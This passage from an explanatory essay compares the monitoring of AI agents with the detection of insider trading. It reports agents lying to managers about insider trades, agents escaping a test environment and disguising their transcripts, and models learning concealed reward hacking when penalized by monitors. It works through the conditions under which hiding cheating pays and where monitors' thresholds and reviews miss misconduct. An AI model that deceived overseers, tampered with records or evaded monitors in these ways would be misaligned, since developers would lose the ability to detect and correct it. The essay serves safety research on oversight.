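| Kept lying when the manager asked, among those that had hidden the reason | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams did all three twice as often as single agents, mostly because they were twice as likely to make the trade. Agents that had made it nearly always lied, whether or not they were in a team. If single agents had traded as often as teams but lied at their own rates, they would have done all three about 60% of the time.

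Some of the lies were clearly responses to the manager's question. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that the manager was asking whether it had known about the merger. It decided to deny this and told her that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

A threat to the organization's survival made the difference between teams and single agents much larger. When given ethical instructions, teams under this threat traded and kept lying in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. Teams also kept up the deception more often than single agents when the prompt stated a high risk of detection.

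Training can make this kind of lying much less common. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, none of which involved insider trading. The share of team runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%, and to 15% when a smaller model trained for honesty also guided the training. These results don't show what would happen if developers instead penalized only the lies that a monitor catches.

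These rates measure how often agents traded on the tip, but not how many shares they bought or how they spread out their purchases. A paced strategy requires an agent to estimate what normal activity looks like and stay within it over many decisions. An agent could be bad at this and still lie convincingly about a single trade.

### Disguised records in the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through a shared internal service. About 700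 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They looked for ways to cheat, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, although OpenAI had not set up this check. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had successfully disguised. All the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, though it could not rule out missing subtler ones.

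The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but very rarely about how to avoid detection by people. OpenAI similarly found little evidence that the agents had tried to mislead human reviewers. It also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that the transcripts OpenAI supplied contained altered output, unless the graders and monitors used a different record.

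The tampering shows that agents may try to deceive a check they expect, even outside an experiment about deception. But as Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?*, it does not establish that training against a monitor taught them to do so.

Disguising a record also poses a different problem for a monitor than pacing does. If the refund agent changed its log to show receipts that customers had never sent, the shop could catch it by keeping a separate copy of the log that the agent cannot edit. A second copy would not help if the agent waived the rule for one extra customer a day, because the log would be accurate and the day's total would still look normal.

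The July agents' activity did not look like normal use. METR estimated that less than 5% of the other entries in the storage area that held their messages looked like ordinary use. During an earlier run of the same test, agents generated so much traffic that the shared service became unavailable. OpenAI later tested a system that reviews risky actions before they run, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

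Even so, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. In late June, an alert had already led OpenAI's staff to find agents using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents did not have to blend in to avoid being stopped, because people saw warning signs and did not act on them, a problem that a more sensitive statistical test would not have fixed.

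METR describes two agents whose reasoning resembled an insider's. One considered keeping a method to itself, because someone might fix the weakness if other agents rushed to use it. Insiders who share a limit face a similar problem. The other agent chose a stolen account that looked well established, so that its request for data was more likely to succeed. These are only two examples among more than a thousand agents, and METR considered even its clearest evidence of attempts to evade people relatively weak.

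### Evading a monitor without trying to

Anthropic found no concealment in the four incidents it assessed in September. It attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing their task. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts. One that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed this incident because it concluded from that reasoning that no real harm was occurring. The same type of monitor caught the other incidents, and the new monitors for blocking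 actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

A model can therefore get past a monitor without planning to. In follow-up questioning, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted more readily that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that how openly it answers depends on who might see the answers, but it isn't evidence about whether the model limits its misbehavior to avoid an alarm. Anthropic also made this assessment itself, although METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

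### What evidence of pacing would look like

Only the market simulations directly address pacing, and their agents are trading programs that learned in artificial markets. The evidence on language models concerns lies, disguised records and misleading reasoning.

Deployed agents may still pace their misbehavior, because these investigations were unlikely to detect it. Investigators concentrated on serious incidents and looked for suspicious actions, altered records or reasoning about evasion. An agent that made a few extra "mistakes" a day might show none of these signs. Conspicuous offenders are probably overrepresented among the known cases, as they are among prosecuted insiders.

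Evidence of pacing would have to come from how an agent's behavior changes when the monitor changes. In the earlier example, an agent that knew the refund shop's threshold issued six more deliberate refunds a day when the threshold rose from 64 to 71. On any one day, this difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Over 30 days at each threshold, it would be more than three times its standard error. The number of honest mistakes would not depend on the threshold, so a difference that large would be good evidence that the agent was adapting to the monitor, provided the shop had ruled out other changes between the two months.

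## Can penalizing what a monitor catches teach a model to hide?

If the refund agent issued more improper refunds after the shop raised its threshold, it might have planned this or picked up the habit in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the developer removes the score whenever a monitor catches cheating, training favors both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses.

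Suppose the agent sometimes approves requests with no receipt and sometimes approves requests with an illegible one, and the monitor notices only missing receipts. Penalizing what the monitor catches will make approvals without receipts rare and may strengthen the habit of approving illegible ones. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the monitor exists. Hochberg calls the result concealed cheating, meaning cheating that a monitor detects less often than open cheating, whatever the reason.

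A legal penalty influences a person's decisions, while a penalty in training changes the model directly. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that a person's wealth limits how much a court can take, whereas an AI company writes the training objective and so chooses the size of the penalty.

Hochberg compares penalties in training to natural selection. One example is an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria used a separate test to eliminate any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it, although programs this simple can't plan to deceive anyone.

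### When does concealment pay?

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task can't be solved. Some tasks have no legitimate solution. Completing a task earns a reward of 1 point. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts e points, cheating subtracts k, and concealing the cheating subtracts a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability D and concealed cheating with a lower probability d. Under the penalty, cheating that the monitor catches earns no reward.

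The table uses D = 0.9, d = 0.3, c = 0.1, k = 0.05 and e = 0.2.

| Action | Payoff without the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 1 − e = 0.80 | 1 − e = 0.80 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 1 − k = 0.95 | 1 − D − k = 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k = 0.85 | 1 − d − c − k = 0.55 |
| Reporting that the task can't be solved | 0 | 0 |

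Open cheating earns the highest reward on every task when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes honest work the best-rewarded strategy on solvable tasks and concealed cheating the best-rewarded on unsolvable ones.

Concealed cheating beats open cheating when 1 − d − c − k is greater than 1 − D − k, which simplifies to

D − d > c.

In the example, concealment reduces the chance of detection by 0.6 and costs only 0.1. Because honest work earns nothing on an unsolvable task, the agent will keep cheating there unless concealed cheating pays less than zero. That requires

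d > 1 − c − k,

or 0.85 in the example, almost three times the actual figure. The monitor would also have to catch more than 95% of open cheating, because at 90% open cheating still earns 0.05.

Suppose a fifth of tasks are unsolvable and the agent knows which ones. Before the penalty, it learns to cheat openly on every task, and the monitor flags 90% of tasks. Afterward, it cheats only on the unsolvable fifth, and the monitor flags 6% of tasks. The penalty has greatly reduced cheating, but a developer who assumed that the monitor still caught 90% of cheating would estimate that the agent cheats on about 7% of tasks, when it actually cheats on 20%.

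An agent that can't tell which tasks are solvable will also cheat on some that it could have solved. If it thinks a task has probability w of being unsolvable, the average reward for honest work is 0.8 × (1 − w), which falls below the 0.55 from concealed cheating once w exceeds 31%. Concealed cheating can also take a long time to spread if it is rare at first. In some of Hochberg's simulations, honest work became nearly universal after the penalty, and concealed cheating took over later.

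According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This fits the theoretical model of where cheating arises.

### Do larger fines help?

A developer could also subtract a fine, φ, each time the monitor flags a task. This makes open cheating even less attractive compared with concealed cheating. It also punishes honest agents, because the monitor sometimes flags them by mistake. If the false positive rate is f, an agent that gives up on an unsolvable task pays φf on average, and one that conceals its cheating pays φd. The fine therefore stops concealed cheating on these tasks only if

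φ(d − f) > 1 − d − c − k.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.55. With a false positive rate of 5%, the fine has to exceed 2.2 times the reward for a task, and at 25% it has to exceed 11 times the reward. If the monitor flags honest work 30% of the time, as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine is large enough. Similarly, higher legal penalties are a poor substitute for better investigation of insiders.

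Gans and Holden conclude that rare, random audits with large penalties can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce what agents gain from misconduct or make concealment harder. Stronger audits also lead agents to better hide any misconduct that the audits fail to deter.

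### Removing the reward for cheating

The developer can instead repair the flaw that rewards cheating, for example by scoring code on tests that the agent can't see or change. Open cheating then earns −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.15, whether or not the monitor notices. Neither earns more than giving up, so training no longer favors concealment. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and if they use the same monitor to find them, the flaws it misses will remain.

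Another option is to keep the penalty and reward the agent for reporting that a task can't be solved. Some reports will be false, so the developer checks a share σ of all reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. If the reward for a correct report is r, the average reward for a report is r[1 − σ(1 − w)]. The next table shows what an agent does in the example if r is 0.7.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly if w is | Conceals cheating if w is | Reports if w is |
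|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 20% | never | above 20% |
| 31% | below 31% | never | above 31% |
| 60% | below 31% | 31% to 64% | above 64% |

With too few checks, the agent gives up on tasks that it would otherwise have attempted honestly. With too many checks, reporting is no longer worth the risk for an agent that is unsure, so it goes back to concealed cheating. The best share to check depends on how much the agent gains from concealed cheating, which the developer can't learn from the monitor's alarms alone.

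The timing of the reward for reports also matters. When Hochberg simulated a single neural network and introduced the penalty and the reward together, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 ended in honest reporting. A likely reason is that false reports on solvable tasks earn less than honest work, so training on those tasks can discourage the network from reporting at all.

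OpenAI is expanding graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. According to Hochberg, it also leaves rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalizing them could teach models to evade the monitors. The drawback is that models are still rewarded for any cheating in those samples.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this tradeoff in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They confined what a model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters after training. This can prevent even cheating that the monitor can't detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

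### A monitor kept out of training

If a monitor raises fewer alarms, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. To tell which, Hochberg proposes a divergence test, which compares the monitor used in training with a second monitor that played no part in training. The developer also can't use the second monitor to choose which version of a model to release, because that would select for versions that evade it.

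Suppose the second monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating instead of 30%. If the agent conceals cheating on a fifth of tasks, the training monitor flags 6% of tasks and the second monitor flags 12%. In general, the expected difference is

(d′ − d) × κ,

where d′ is the second monitor's detection probability and κ is the share of tasks with concealed cheating. Under Hochberg's formula, the developer needs to run both monitors on about 185 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at a 5% false positive rate. If the agent conceals cheating on only 2% of tasks, it takes about 1,850.

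These figures assume that no open cheating remains, that neither monitor flags honest work, and that the two miss cases independently. If the second monitor raises more false alarms, the two will disagree even when there is no cheating.

The test fails if the agent's concealment also works on the second monitor. This happened in the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which penalized a small language model whenever another language model judged that it was cheating on coding tasks. During training, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second monitor is therefore more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as whether the code passes hidden tests.

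### What 266 training runs show

Hochberg used hidden tests to reanalyze 266 training runs that Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy had released. The runs rewarded coding models for passing one visible test and penalized them according to a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Hochberg measured the gap between the share of answers that passed the visible test and the share that also passed the hidden ones. A large gap could mean that the model wrote code just to pass the visible test, but ordinary errors can also cause one.

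A low probe score was a poor guide to behavior. Of the 119 runs with an average score of 0.1 or less, 75 had gaps of more than 10 percentage points. Hochberg then ran the same answers through the original model, from before this training, and applied the same probe to its internal representations. Only 67 of these 119 runs also scored low on this check, and 33 of those still had gaps of more than 10 points.

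This doesn't show that the penalties increased concealment. Large gaps were less common in runs with stronger penalties, as a comparison with 29 unpenalized runs shows:

| Strength of the penalty | Runs | Share with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

The penalties also applied from the start of training, so the runs can't show what happens when a developer adds a penalty after discovering cheating. They don't provide the costs and detection probabilities needed to test Hochberg's two conditions either.

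### When does training against a monitor work?

Other experiments have produced concealment in some cases and real improvement in others. The result depends partly on whether the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) based training on scores of 2 for a lie that a detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If every lie had the same chance of detection, lying would score lower on average than telling the truth once that chance exceeded one in three. But models trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies in the original data lied in more than 85% of responses. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

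Training with detectors that caught more than 90% of lies generally produced honest models. A weaker detector could also work if training kept the model close to an honest original. With realistic detectors, models that learned from a fixed set of examples lied in fewer than 25% of responses, probably because they couldn't try different lies and see which ones succeeded.

Wong and colleagues tested the role of error patterns more directly by simulating monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. When errors are random, every way of cheating is equally likely to be caught, so concealment has no advantage (in Hochberg's terms, D equals d).

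Simple penalties mostly failed in Wong and colleagues' coding tasks, but better designs worked on other tasks. For medical questions, they used easier tasks, a more sensitive alarm and a stronger judge. The model then agreed with patients' wrong guesses only as often as a model trained without any reward for doing so. Similar changes stopped another model from inventing facts in biographies, although a probe was much less effective there than a judge.

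Easier tasks also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, all the runs on hard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on easier ones. This fits Hochberg's prediction that agents cheat when they doubt they can solve a task. Hochberg also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which penalizing cheating prevented both the cheating and its spread to other misbehavior, but the cheating in that study was blatant and easy to detect.

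How the developer applies the penalty can also determine whether the monitor keeps working. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), monitors that only adjusted the reward kept cheating low in all three runs and afterward still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating answers. When training instead directly changed the model's internal activity to lower the monitors' scores, the monitors flagged none of the answers in that set.

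A low suspicion score from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that training has worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) compares runs that differed only in random seed. With one monitor, all three runs finished with a median suspicion score of zero, but their cheating rates ranged from 16% to 94% of answers. Another monitor had passed its test before training, but Zhou and Tao then applied it at a different point in the text. Its suspicion scores were close to zero, even though every run learned to cheat in at least 95% of answers.

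There is less evidence about released models. OpenAI avoids scoring the reasoning that its models write before they answer, but it discovered it had accidentally done so for several released models. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees with OpenAI's conclusions, but puts the chance that the models learned to leave concerning thoughts out of their reasoning at perhaps 3%.

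## What carries over to monitoring AI agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic can't assume that training has removed misbehavior, so they also monitor the agents that work inside their own companies. This is easier than policing a market in some ways, because an AI company can keep a full record of what an agent did, rerun the agent on the same work, and stop it without going to court. But the company may be watching thousands of copies of one model, and those copies produce most of the activity in which misbehavior could hide.

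### What a developer can do that a regulator can't

Kyle's market maker sees one number per auction, whereas a developer can read every command an agent ran and often the reasoning it wrote down beforehand. The developer's access is like being able to inspect each trader's account from the first day.

A company can review an agent's past actions only if it kept a record of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's second such report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several helpers, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check.

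A developer can also change the baseline, whereas a regulator can't tell noise traders to stop trading. Suppose the refund shop buys better receipt-reading software, which cuts the agent's honest mistake rate from 1% to 0.25%. The shop now expects about 12 honest mistakes a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Fourteen deliberately wrong refunds would then raise the day's count by four standard deviations instead of two.

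Rerunning old requests can make the baseline more precise. Suppose the shop does this and finds that all 50 daily mistakes come from 100 requests with barely legible receipts, which the agent misreads half the time. Even one improper refund among the other 4,900 requests would then be suspicious.

Reruns are informative only if the agent behaves in them as it does at work. Anthropic's April 2026 update on alignment risk relies mainly on evidence from real internal use, because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. In one exercise it describes, staff trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit methods missed the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behavior.

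Weak evidence is more useful for monitoring AI agents than for prosecuting insider trading. A developer can pause a session on a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong, without the proof a prosecutor needs to convince a court.

### What works against the monitor

Competition between insiders helps the market because rivals who know the same thing quickly reveal it through their trades. But copies of one AI model may have no reason to compete. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers. Copies could also misbehave in the same way without communicating.

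The similarity between copies of a model helps the developer in one way. If reviewers confirm that one copy misbehaves in a particular way, they know what to look for in the others, and the developer can retrain the model behind all of them. A regulator who catches one insider learns much less about other insiders.

A harder problem is that the agent produces much of its own cover, whereas an insider can't control how much noise traders trade. If the refund agent has issued 14 deliberate refunds every day since its launch, a shop that learns the baseline from the agent's record will center it on 64 refunds a day, and the deliberate ones will never look unusual. Setting the baseline from a hand-checked sample of requests would avoid this.

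Random checks may also not deter AI agents. Ticket checks work in Munich because passengers dislike paying €60, but an agent may not weigh the risk of an alarm the same way. A developer who checks 5% of sessions can count on finding some of the misbehavior in those sessions, but can't assume that the checks will prevent misbehavior in the rest.

Finally, much of the theory concerns totals, but a single harmful act by an agent may be enough. Anthropic argues in its April update that a model willing to attack would probably do so several times, giving monitors several chances to catch it. Even a model that set its attack rate with the aim of attacking exactly once would, more often than not, either not attack at all or attack at least twice.

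Suppose a model has many opportunities to attack and a small, independent chance of attacking at each. At the rate that maximizes the chance of exactly one attack, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks more than once 26% of the time. The 63% chance that it attacks "never or at least twice" is less comforting than it sounds, because more than half of that is the chance of no attack. When the model attacks at all, it does so exactly once 58% of the time.

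### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them involve serious misbehavior. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad sessions and 1% of the others raises 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day.

These rates are plausible. Anthropic reported in its April update that its main monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, cited three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about two per 100,000. The office also asked which models, period and types of evaluation those runs covered, so this figure is only a rough guide to the base rate.

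If the company's reviewers can read 50 sessions a day and pick alarms at random, they will find a bad session about once every two and a half days. They can find bad sessions much more often if the company raises the threshold until the monitor produces only 50 alarms a day. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that reviewers recognize every bad session they read.

| Sessions people can read per day | False positive rate this allows | Bad sessions found, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
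|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 | 1% | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| 200 | 0.19% | 6.1 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.046% | 4.4 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.017% | 3.4 | 17% |

The review budget therefore sets the threshold. Cutting the budget from 1,008 sessions to 50 reduces the reading by 95% but catches 45% fewer attacks, which may be a worthwhile tradeoff. The result depends on how high the top-scoring honest sessions score. If sessions from some legitimate task, such as a security test, regularly score as high as real attacks, they can fill all 50 review places every day.

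An automatic response doesn't use up the reviewers' time, so it can have a lower threshold. Suppose the company pauses every session that the original monitor flags, interrupting 1,000 honest sessions each day to stop 8 bad ones. If pausing prevents the harm, the policy is worthwhile when a bad session does more than 125 times as much damage as a needless pause.

A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently and checks only what the first one flagged, it leaves about 10 false alarms and 6.4 true ones. People could read all of these and find more true alarms than they would by reading 50 from the first monitor alone.

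This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If half of the false alarms come from tasks that both wrongly flag, about 500 remain. Independence is hard to ensure when one company's models do all the work. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of internal agents. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company to test whether the monitors cover every use, can detect a rogue agent and deserve trust. Anthropic considered whether Claude monitors might cover for Claude agents and found no sign of it, though it says its tests were small and probably not very realistic.

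Adding up alarms by agent can help even more. Suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 1,000 agents with 100 sessions each, so an honest agent averages one alarm a day. If all ten bad sessions belong to one agent, it averages about nine. A rule that flags any agent with six or more alarms will catch it 98% of the time, and will produce about one false flag every two days across all the honest agents. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but an honest agent with an unusual assignment might set off the monitor all day.

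The same rule is nearly useless if the ten bad sessions come from ten different agents, because each agent then averages only 1.8 alarms. If the misbehavior comes from the model itself, the developer can add up the alarms from all the model's sessions, but the expected daily total rises only from 1,000 to 1,008, with a standard deviation of about 31. Even if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly, it would need almost three months of daily totals to have a 50% chance of detecting the increase, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

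### What developers have published

In October 2025, Anthropic completed a pilot report, its first on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR reviewed it (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and its April update include detailed figures on monitoring.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | 25% of outputs with actions from the most common agent tools, 0.2% of other traffic with tool use, 0.02% of all traffic |
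| Alarms | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of monitored traffic |
| Transcripts that people read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |
| Test cases flagged | 91% of 187 synthetic attacks | All synthetic dangerous transcripts, 5 of 7 real reckless or risky ones |

The April column describes a monitor that reads both the agent's instructions and its output. A second monitor reads only the output and covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. Anything it flags also goes to the first monitor.

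The low percentages understate coverage of long sessions, because each sample includes what the agent did earlier. If an agent takes nine more actions after a bad one, the monitor has ten chances to see it. The chance that it does is 94% at a sampling rate of 25%, but only 2% at a rate of 0.2%. According to the August commentary, which gives the same sampling rates, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred where the company sampled 0.2%.

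At Anthropic, a second stage discards 95% of the main monitor's alarms, and software then summarizes the rest so that researchers can choose what to read. To test this stage, staff added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, and four got through to researchers. With only five transcripts, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases they lose.

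In two real incidents, Claude accidentally deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither got past the second stage, probably because its filters focus on the most dangerous kinds of behavior.

People also make mistakes at the last step. Claude's coding tool often asks employees to approve a command before running it. The February report says that even simple attempts to make a command look relevant can fool them, probably because almost nothing they review is malicious. Axelsson expected the same inattention from security officers. Anthropic later found that reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use longer.

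In its April update, Anthropic acknowledges that some internal use escapes monitoring in ways a model could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitors. It thinks its models are unlikely to exploit these gaps unless something in their instructions reveals them. Anthropic removed the details from the public version so that future models would not learn them from training data or web searches, and it acknowledges that its defenses rely considerably on secrecy. Insiders in the market models know the detection rule, so the market models may be a better guide to what would happen if those details leaked than to the current situation.

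OpenAI has published less about its error rates. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers. Probes first check a model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's actions, and an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow before people respond. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

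GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published figures how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often the whole process brings those attacks to a person's attention. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Studies of prosecuted insiders have the same weakness, since they too may cover only the obvious cases. GovAI knows of no other AI company that has published anything about this kind of monitoring.

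Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Which market methods transfer

The SEC catches some careful insiders by linking their trades over many years. An AI company can likewise keep cumulative records as well as set alarms for single events. According to the August commentary, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. It caught several attacks made through stolen customer accounts only by looking across many requests. Some customers have asked it to retain nothing,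 so keeping longer records conflicts with privacy, as it does with the SEC's database of orders.

Cumulative records help only if the company knows which sessions belong together. This is harder to establish for agents than for brokerage accounts, which have owners, because an agent may exist for a single task and leave notes for its successor. Fried and Sabin report that one unreleased OpenAI model added instructions to ignore developer messages when summarizing its earlier work, and that the company found 27 such summaries. A monitor should therefore be able to group sessions by shared memory, customer, task and model version. Even then, under the square root law, an agent can stay hidden if it misbehaves less often as its record grows.

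Matching activity to later outcomes carries over less easily, because there is no single outcome, like a price change, to check for every kind of misbehavior. A company might check whether code failed, whether data disappeared or who received a refund, but it has to keep records of the activity until the outcome appears. After the unlogged agent deleted the jobs, Anthropic had no record of the agent's activity to match to the deletion.

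Random review of sessions below the threshold can reveal that the monitor is missing many bad sessions, but it rarely finds isolated cases. If reviewers read 50 unflagged sessions a day for 60 days and all 3,000 are honest, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged sessions is bad. With 99,000 unflagged sessions a day, there could still be almost 100 bad ones daily. In the earlier example, where the monitor misses two bad sessions a day, reviewers would find one about every three years.

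Planted test cases are a better way to estimate how many cases go undetected, and unlike detection-controlled estimation, they don't depend on an assumed curve. An AI company can insert 100 simulated attacks into ordinary traffic and count how many its staff find. If they find 80, the probability of detecting attacks like these is probably between 71% and 87%. If the staff also confirm eight real cases a day, the company can estimate that about ten occur each day.

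The planted cases have to go through the entire process. If the monitor flags 90% of them, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 90% of the ones that reach them, the company finds about 65% of attacks, even though its monitor flags 90%. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish how many simulated attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

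Planting test cases regularly can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. According to the August commentary, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers for dangerous biology did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate its models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. A test case planted in that traffic on the first day would have exposed the gap almost a year earlier.

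The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the planted misbehavior resembles real misbehavior. If the refund shop plants only requests with missing receipts, it learns nothing about an agent that approves requests with illegible receipts. Anthropic's April figures suggest this is a real risk, because the monitor flagged every synthetic dangerous transcript but missed two of the seven real ones.

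### Monitors that read content and reasoning

The comparison with markets may seem to underrate modern monitors, because order flow is only a number, whereas a language model can read that an agent noticed a missing receipt and decided to approve the refund anyway. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring written reasoning for the intent to misbehave is a promising addition to other safety methods. A single explicit statement of that intent can be close to proof. Honest agents almost never write one, so the square root law would not protect an agent that did.

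But a monitor that reads reasoning still has to decide what to flag. Its scores have a baseline in ordinary activity, and any threshold can produce false alarms and missed misbehavior. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic and caught 72% of single outputs in which a model had been told to act misaligned. It sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Ordinary activity also hid misbehavior from the monitor that reads instructions as well as outputs. Its detection rate on a set of hard test cases fell from 87% to 63% when a long stretch of harmless work came first.

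Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is responding with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and it already uses some in production. Lindsey's team says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

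How much the statistical limits matter therefore depends on how often the agent's written reasoning reveals its misbehavior. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning reveals 90% of the wrong refunds it makes deliberately. The limits then apply only to the other 10%, which look like misread receipts even to a careful reader. If the agent stops writing down its reasons, the limits apply to nearly all of its deliberate wrong refunds.

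Anthropic makes a similar exception in its April update. It estimates that its monitors would catch most kinds of misaligned behavior by a coding agent, but not strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. A single poor answer looks like an ordinary failure, however closely someone reads it. To detect sandbagging, a developer has to compare many answers with what the model can do when it tries.
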